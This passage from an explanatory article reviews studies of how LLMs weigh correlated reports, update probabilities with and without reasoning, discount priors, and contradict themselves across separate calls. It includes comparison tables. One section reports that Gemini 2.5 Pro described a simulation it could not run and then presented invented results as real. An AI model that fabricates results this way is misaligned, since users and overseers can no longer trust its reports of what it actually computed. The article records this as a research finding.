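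|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 35% | 1 | 1 | 3 | 86% |
| 0.3 | 74.9% | 19.9% | 0.527 | 0.176 | 1.702 | 74% |
| 0.6 | 68.8% | 10.1% | 0.243 | 0.031 | 1.274 | 69% |
| 1 | 65% | 0% | 0 | 0 | 1 | 65% |

As the correlation rises, more of the errors come from the reading and fewer from the copying. Extra reports cannot correct errors in the reading, so the second and third reports add less. In the top row, the reading is always right and only the copying goes wrong, so all three reports count in full even though they come from one source.

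If a source's reports split two to one, they provide exactly as much evidence as one report, because a "1" and a "0" from the same source cancel. This holds at every correlation below 1, and at a correlation of 1 the reports cannot split.

### Who got the right answer

The prompt gave the LLM everything the program used: the prior, the two error rates, the correlation, and which source each report came from. The experiment therefore tests whether a model can combine dependent evidence once it knows the dependence, not whether it would notice the dependence by itself. Shao and colleagues then estimated how many independent reports each model's answers implied for three agreeing reports from one source:

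| | Answers within 0.001 of the exact one | Correlation 0 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact answer | – | 3 | 1.702 | 1.274 | 1 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2,974 | 2.997 | 1.700 | 1.274 | 1.000 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 2,975 | 3.000 | 1.702 | 1.275 | 1.000 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 1,114 | 3.908 | 2.640 | 2.177 | 2.914 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 599 | 0.788 | 0.672 | 0.782 | 0.124 |

Opus and Sol made almost no errors. Haiku gave agreeing reports too much weight at every level of correlation. At a correlation of 1, where the second and third reports only repeat the first, it treated the three as 2.9 independent reports, which would raise a 50% prior to 86% instead of 65%. Luna gave the reports too little weight. Its most common answer was the prior, and on average its log-odds moved only about 28% as far as the evidence justified.

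Opus and Sol ran with reasoning on at low effort, while Haiku and Luna ran without it, so the gap between the pairs may reflect the setting as much as the model. Writing out its working helped Haiku. On 998 of the cases, it matched the exact answer 375 times when it could do this and 75 times when the prompt told it not to. Two open-weight models without a reasoning mode, Qwen2.5 32B and Gemma 3 27B, also overcounted, treating the three reports as 3.4 and 5.5 independent ones at a correlation of 1.

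### Telling the model to count each source once

A common remedy for double counting is to tell the model to count each source once. Shao and colleagues told the models to use only the earliest report from each source. This is cruder than Shortliffe's requirement to put dependent evidence in a single rule, because the expert who writes the rule can give the group more weight than a single finding.

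The table gives each model's error with and without the instruction. The error is the mean squared difference between the model's probability and the exact one, which equals the model's expected Brier score minus the best possible score. The first row gives the error of a formula that multiplies all six likelihood ratios as if the reports were independent.

| | Correlation 0 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
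| Formula that assumes independence | 0 | 0.009 | 0.021 | 0.030 |
| Opus and Sol | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Haiku | 0.014 | 0.019 | 0.022 | 0.031 |
| Luna | 0.079 | 0.047 | 0.043 | 0.029 |
| Opus and Sol, counting once | 0.044 | 0.023 | 0.012 | 0.000 |
| Haiku, counting once | 0.043 | 0.025 | 0.013 | 0.001 |
| Luna, counting once | 0.065 | 0.045 | 0.038 | 0.026 |

Opus and Sol followed the instruction in every case and lost accuracy wherever the extra reports contained information. At a correlation of 0, their expected Brier scores were about a third above the best possible 0.133. Haiku mostly followed the instruction, which hurt its accuracy at low correlations and helped at high ones. Luna improved a little at a correlation of 0, although it rarely followed the instruction. Its answer matched the count-once figure in 165 of 744 cases, and in 164 of those the figure was just the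 prior. Its gains at the other correlations could be due to chance.

A milder note said that copies add nothing, that the value of further original reports depends on how the reports arise, and that the models should avoid both overcounting and undercounting. It did almost no harm, but it also helped Haiku little. At a correlation of 1, it cut Haiku's error by 0.003, compared with 0.030 for the count-once instruction. Shao and colleagues recommend testing the instruction on questions with known answers, separately for each model and prompt, and adopting it only if the Brier score clearly improves.

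A pipeline that asked an LLM how reliable each report was, one at a time, would get six correct answers of 65%. If it then multiplied the ratios, it would have the error shown in the first row of the table. This naive formula did better than Haiku at low correlations and about as well at high ones, and it did far better than Luna except at a correlation of 1. Opus and Sol beat it whenever the reports were dependent. A formula that wrongly assumes independence can therefore be worth using with a weak model but make the results worse with a strong one.

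### When the prompt leaves out the numbers

Real evidence does not come with stated error rates and correlations. In a follow-up on 998 cases, Shao and colleagues withheld the correlation and the two error rates that produce it. The prompt still gave the prior, the 65% reliability and the source of each report, and described the correlation as low, moderate, high or very high. Opus matched the exact answer in 319 cases and Sol in 435. Both had matched it in all 998 before the numbers were withheld.

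Even these figures overstate how well the models did. Opus and Sol each answered with the prior in 276 cases, evidently those in which the evidence for 1 and for 0 cancels and the correlation makes no difference. In the other 722 cases, Opus had 43 matches and Sol had 159.

However, requiring a match within 0.001 is strict when the prompt gives only a word for the correlation, and the typical error was small. When the prompt called the correlation "moderate", Opus treated three agreeing reports as 1.86 independent ones on average, instead of the correct 1.70. Starting from 50%, this gives 76% rather than 74%. Both models still gave agreeing reports less weight when the correlation was stronger. The averages may hide larger errors in individual cases. Shao and colleagues added this test after seeing their main results, and Opus ran through a different service, so the comparison with the main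 run is imperfect.

The models still knew which reports shared a source, whereas an agent reading the web has to work that out and then allow for it when weighing the evidence. Shao and colleagues cite a study of medical evidence by Krishna and colleagues, in which models could recognise that several papers described the same trial but still gave those papers too much weight.

### Updating with and without reasoning

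Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, found that LLMs without reasoning update badly even when they have all the numbers. In one of their tests, a program invents protein classes, the attributes of each class, and experiments that measure those attributes. The LLM gets the prior, the probability distributions and the experimental results, and must give a probability for each class. Without reasoning, all five open-weight models gave the correct class a final probability that was, on average, at least 30 percentage points lower than an exact Bayesian program's.

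In one small example with four classes, the exact probabilities after a single measurement were 96.7% for one class and 3.3% for another. Gemma 4 31B answered 64.3% and 35.7% without reasoning, and gave the exact figures with reasoning. Across the full test, models with reasoning came close to the exact answer however many experiments they were given. Most of their remaining errors came from arithmetic mistakes or from running out of space before finishing.

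Reasoning was not enough when the probabilities had no simple formula and needed a simulation. Gemini 2.5 Pro identified the need for a simulation, described one that it could not run, and reported invented results. For one protein, it answered 85% when the correct probability was 26%. When Filbry and colleagues let it run Python code, it wrote a correct simulation and answered 27%.

The two studies agree more than their headline results suggest. The accurate models in Shao and colleagues' study and in the protein test had both reasoning and full information. Haiku and Luna, like the models that failed the protein test, had full information but no reasoning. Neither study shows that an LLM combines evidence well when it must itself estimate the error rates and the dependence.

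### How much the prior counts

In many applications the prior is not a number in the prompt but whatever answer the model already favours. Kawada and Kellis (2026), in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, measured how much this counts in twelve open-weight models. They read off the probability a model assigned to each possible answer to a problem, then did so again after a calculator or a user had proposed an answer, which was often wrong. For example, a calculator might report 137 for 4 × 28 + 15, which is 127. They fitted the results with

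log-odds after = w × log-odds before + push from the message

Under Bayes' rule, w, the weight on the model's prior log odds, is 1. In nine models tested on arithmetic, it was between 0.20 and 0.65. Suppose a model favours the right answer over a wrong one by 16 to 1, and a message favours the wrong one with a likelihood ratio of 4. Bayes' rule leaves odds of 4 to 1 for the right answer. With w = 0.5, the prior odds shrink to 4 to 1, and the message then brings them to even. The prior shrank more when the proposed answer came from a tool than when it came from a user.

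These models underweight the prior, whereas Luna underweighted the evidence, so no single correction would work for both. The tasks also differ, since Luna had a stated prior and Kawada and Kellis measured an unstated one.

The same shrinking affects a series of messages, because each new one also discounts the ones before it. When a second, different message supported the same answer, the combined effect was smaller than the sum of the two separate effects, by 39% to 71% of the first message's effect. If each message alone would add 2 to the log-odds, the pair would add between 2.6 and 3.2 instead of 4. If the messages are independent, this undercounts the evidence and gives later messages more weight than earlier ones, contrary to Bayes' rule. The models discounted exact repeats much more heavily, as they should. The discounting therefore gave some protection against the simplest form of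 double counting, but it also reduced the effect of new evidence.

The three studies asked rather different things of the models:

| | Shao and colleagues | Filbry and colleagues | Kawada and Kellis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | Four commercial models from 2026 and two older open-weight ones | Gemini 2.5 Pro and five open-weight models | Twelve open-weight models |
| Task | Combine six reports about a hidden state | Identify a protein or an animal; forecast events | Solve a problem after seeing a proposed answer |
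| Information in the prompt | All error rates and the correlation, except in one follow-up | Everything for proteins; no probabilities for animals or forecasts | The proposed answer and who proposed it |
| Standard of comparison | Exact probability | Exact probability, or the model's own other answers | Bayes' rule applied to the model's own starting point |

### Contradictions between separate calls

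All of these tests put the evidence in one prompt. Many pipelines instead ask for each number in a separate call, and the LLM cannot see its earlier answers. To find out whether such answers fit together, Filbry and colleagues looked for Dutch books. A Dutch book is a set of bets, each at a price the bettor considers fair, that together lose money whatever happens. One exists exactly when the bettor's probabilities break a basic rule of probability. These are answers from Gemini 2.5 Pro in separate conversations:

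| Rule | One question | Answer | Another question | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An event and its opposite add up to 100% | Will China blockade or quarantine Taiwan before 1 September 2026? | 35% | Will it not do so? | 88% |
| A stricter condition cannot be more likely | Will Russia control at least 70% of Donbas at the end of October 2026? | 60% | At least 75%? | 80% |
| Two descriptions of one event get the same probability | Will an India–Pakistan conflict kill at least 1,000 people before 2027? | 3% | Will the death toll reach four figures? | 10% |

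Someone who accepted the first pair of figures would pay 35 cents for a contract worth $1 if China acted and 88 cents for one worth $1 if it did not. The two contracts cost $1.23 together, and exactly one of them pays out, so the buyer loses 23 cents either way.

Filbry and colleagues tested three models on ten sets of questions for each rule. When they asked each question in a separate conversation, more than half of the sets contained a contradiction for almost every combination of model and rule. When they asked the same questions within one conversation, the rate fell to 10% for Gemini, and Gemma 4 31B contradicted itself in one set out of 30.

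These counts probably exaggerate the problem. They include every difference, however small, and the models' answers were partly random, so even asking the same question twice could have produced a "contradiction". Accuracy also matters more than consistency. After answering 35%, a model that can see its answer only has to subtract to get 65%, and both figures are then wrong by the same amount. In separate conversations, the answer of 88% gives a second estimate of 12% for the first question. The average of the two estimates, 23.5%, cannot have a larger squared error than they have on average. This may be why Nafar and colleagues got better probability tables by asking about each value separately and rescaling the answers than by asking for a whole row at once.

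Errors in the model's answers can distort a ratio of two answers more than an average. Suppose a piece of evidence has a probability of 40% if a hypothesis is true and 20% if it is false, which is a likelihood ratio of 2. If separate calls miss by ten points in opposite directions, the ratio becomes 50/10 = 5 or 30/30 = 1. Murphy's program got its two typicality ratings for each search result in separate calls, so such noise may be one reason it worked best when it discarded most of the weight of the evidence. Asking for both figures in one conversation would at least make the model compare them. A pipeline can also check for contradictions by asking the opposite question in a fresh conversation and flagging any number that changes a lot.

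Separate calls do help when a model can work something out but fails to use it. Kawada and Kellis gave their models logic puzzles, each with a faulty solution. When they asked only whether the solution was valid and let the models show their working, eleven of the twelve rejected at least 90% of the faulty solutions. When they asked the models to solve the puzzle with the same faulty solution in view, the models adopted solutions that they had rejected at least 93% of the time. A pipeline that took the verdict from a separate call and let a program act on it would avoid most of these errors. The models usually answered without much working when solving the puzzle, so more reasoning might narrow the gap.

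Filbry and colleagues also compared the two designs on the game of 20 Questions, in which a player identifies an animal by asking yes-or-no questions. A system called BED-LLM asks an LLM, in separate calls, how likely each answer is for each candidate animal, and a program does the rest of the calculation. BED-LLM's developers had found that it beat the LLM alone with earlier models. With three newer open-weight reasoning models, the LLM alone identified the animal about as often as BED-LLM did. The game is an easy case for both designs because most answers are nearly certain for any given animal, and an answer that rules out an animal still rules it out if the program counts it more than once.
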